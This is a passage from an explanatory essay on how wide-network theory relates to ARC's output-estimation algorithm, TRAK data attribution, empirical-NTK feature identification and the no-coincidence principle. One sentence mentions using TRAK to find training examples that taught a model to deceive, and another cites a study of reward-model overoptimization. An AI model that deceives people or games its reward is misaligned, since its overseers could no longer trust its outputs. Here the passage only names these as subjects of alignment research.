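Wu and colleagues cite Poole, Schoenholz, Pennington, Lee, Jacot, Roberts and Yaida. The theory teams fixed one or more inputs and averaged over random weights, whereas ARC fixes the weights and averages over random inputs. Physicists make a similar distinction when they study impure materials, where an annealed average includes every possible arrangement of the impurities and a quenched average describes a sample whose impurities stay in place.

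The second-layer neurons from the earlier example show the difference. Over random weights and inputs, each has mean zero and variance 2, as the variance recursion of Poole and colleagues predicts. For fixed weights, one neuron has mean 0.8 and another −0.8, and each has variance 1.36. These numbers are consistent, since 0.8² + 1.36 = 2. But averaging over weights cancels the means, which ARC wants to estimate.

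For the same reason, the theory gave contestants little help. 504aldo went through about 25 papers, including work on finite-width corrections and tensor programs, and found no usable method. In the papers that average over weights, every third cumulant is zero, because flipping the sign of all the last-layer weights gives an equally likely network with the opposite output. A single network's third cumulants are usually not zero, and 504aldo's improvement came mainly from them.

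ARC's algorithm builds directly on methods for tracking an uncertain input through a network. In 1999 Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton had formulas for the mean and variance of a ReLU neuron with a Gaussian input. By 2024 other researchers had extended this approach to full covariances, and Wu and colleagues then extended it to arbitrary order. Kirsten Fischer and colleagues explained the general approach in a physics journal in 2022 but implemented only the covariance case. They were physicists, but they weren't members of a company's theory team.

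One experiment depends on the Google Brain signal-propagation papers. To test the algorithm with tanh instead of ReLU, Wu and colleagues chose weight and bias variances that satisfy the criticality condition $\chi = 1$, citing those papers. The experiment is a secondary check in an appendix, and the main result does not depend on it.

The ratio $L/n$ is a looser connection, as it also controls the corrections in the textbook by Roberts and Yaida, probably because each layer in both problems adds a deviation of relative size $1/n$ from a bell curve. ARC's researchers knew the textbook and may have found it a useful guide to what to expect, but they prove their theorem independently of it. Their algorithm uses physics-style mathematics about wide random networks, but not the theory teams' main equations.

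The six authors did not come from the theory teams, and none of them wrote any of the wide-network papers described earlier. Christiano was an outside co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and Hilton helped write OpenAI's study of reward-model overoptimization. The British government's AI Security Institute helped pay for the six authors' research.

### The tangent kernel in trained networks

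Other researchers used the theory more directly, through the neural tangent kernel, the gradient-based similarity that determines an infinitely wide network's predictions. In the earlier example with two training inputs, each had a similarity of 2 to itself and 1 to the other. Suppose a new input has a similarity of 1.5 to the first and 1 to the second. By the kernel equation, raising the first label by 1 raises the new prediction by 0.67, and raising the second label by 1 raises it by 0.17, so the first example influenced the prediction about four times as much.

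TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues at MIT published in 2023, applies this idea to networks of ordinary size. It treats a trained classifier as a linear model whose features are the gradients of its output at the final weights. Modern networks have too many weights to compare these gradients directly, so TRAK projects them onto a few thousand random directions, which roughly preserves their similarities. It then estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction and averages the estimates over several trained networks. In tests on image classifiers and language models, the researchers found that TRAK could match methods that need thousands of trained networks while using only a handful.

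TRAK depends on the theory in a way that ARC's algorithm does not, because it uses the tangent kernel to justify treating the network as a linear model. This dependence is limited, since statisticians had used linear approximations to measure the influence of single data points long before anyone studied infinitely wide networks, and TRAK uses the gradients after training, when they already contain learned features. The TRAK paper presents the method as a general tool for understanding models. It becomes alignment work when someone uses it to find, for example, the training examples that taught a model to deceive.

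Jennifer Lin's 2025 paper "Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK" is closer to interpretability. The empirical kernel is calculated from a real network's current weights. Lin found its main eigenvectors, the patterns across inputs along which it is largest, and compared them with the features already known in two toy problems. One used a small network that stores more features than it has neurons, and the other used a network that had learned modular addition. In both, the leading eigenvectors lined up with the known features. The 2022 forum summary of Roberts and Yaida's textbook had similarly suggested that a network's gradients might be more natural units to interpret than its neurons.

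The method takes the kernel's definition from the theory but works only if the kernel changes during training. In the infinite-width limit the kernel stays constant, so its eigenvectors contain no information about what the network has learned. The evidence comes only from small networks whose features were known in advance, so it doesn't show that the method would find unknown features in a large language model.

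### Random networks as a baseline

ARC's hope of explaining trained networks relies on what it calls the no-coincidence principle. If a network does something that would be extremely unlikely for a random one, there should be a structural reason that can be written down. To make this precise, ARC conjectured that, for a certain surprising property of circuits, there is a fast program that checks explanations. Every circuit with the property would have a short explanation that the program accepts, but almost no random circuit would have any explanation that it accepts.

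The conjecture needs a standard of randomness, since a property is a coincidence only in comparison with what random circuits do. In 2025 John Dunbar and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed wide random neural networks as that standard. A suitable network should give nearly unrelated outputs for different inputs, so that any pattern across inputs would be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that wide random networks behave this way exactly when their activation function is nonlinear and has an average of zero over a standard normal distribution.

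Ordinary ReLU fails because its outputs are never negative, which makes the signals from different inputs more alike with every layer. Subtracting ReLU's average, about 0.40 for standard normal inputs, makes them less alike instead. If the weights keep the variance at 1, a correlation of 0.50 falls under the kernel recursion to 0.43 after one layer, 0.36 after two and about 0.05 after ten. Tanh needs no adjustment because its positive and negative values cancel.

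This result depends on wide-network theory, since the correlations come from the same limit that Lee, Bahri and colleagues used in 2017. Averaging over weights is the right calculation because the question is what a typical random network does. Dunbar and Aaronson proposed a setting for the conjecture but did not prove it. Even a proof would show only that explanations exist, and a developer would still have to find one for a trained model.
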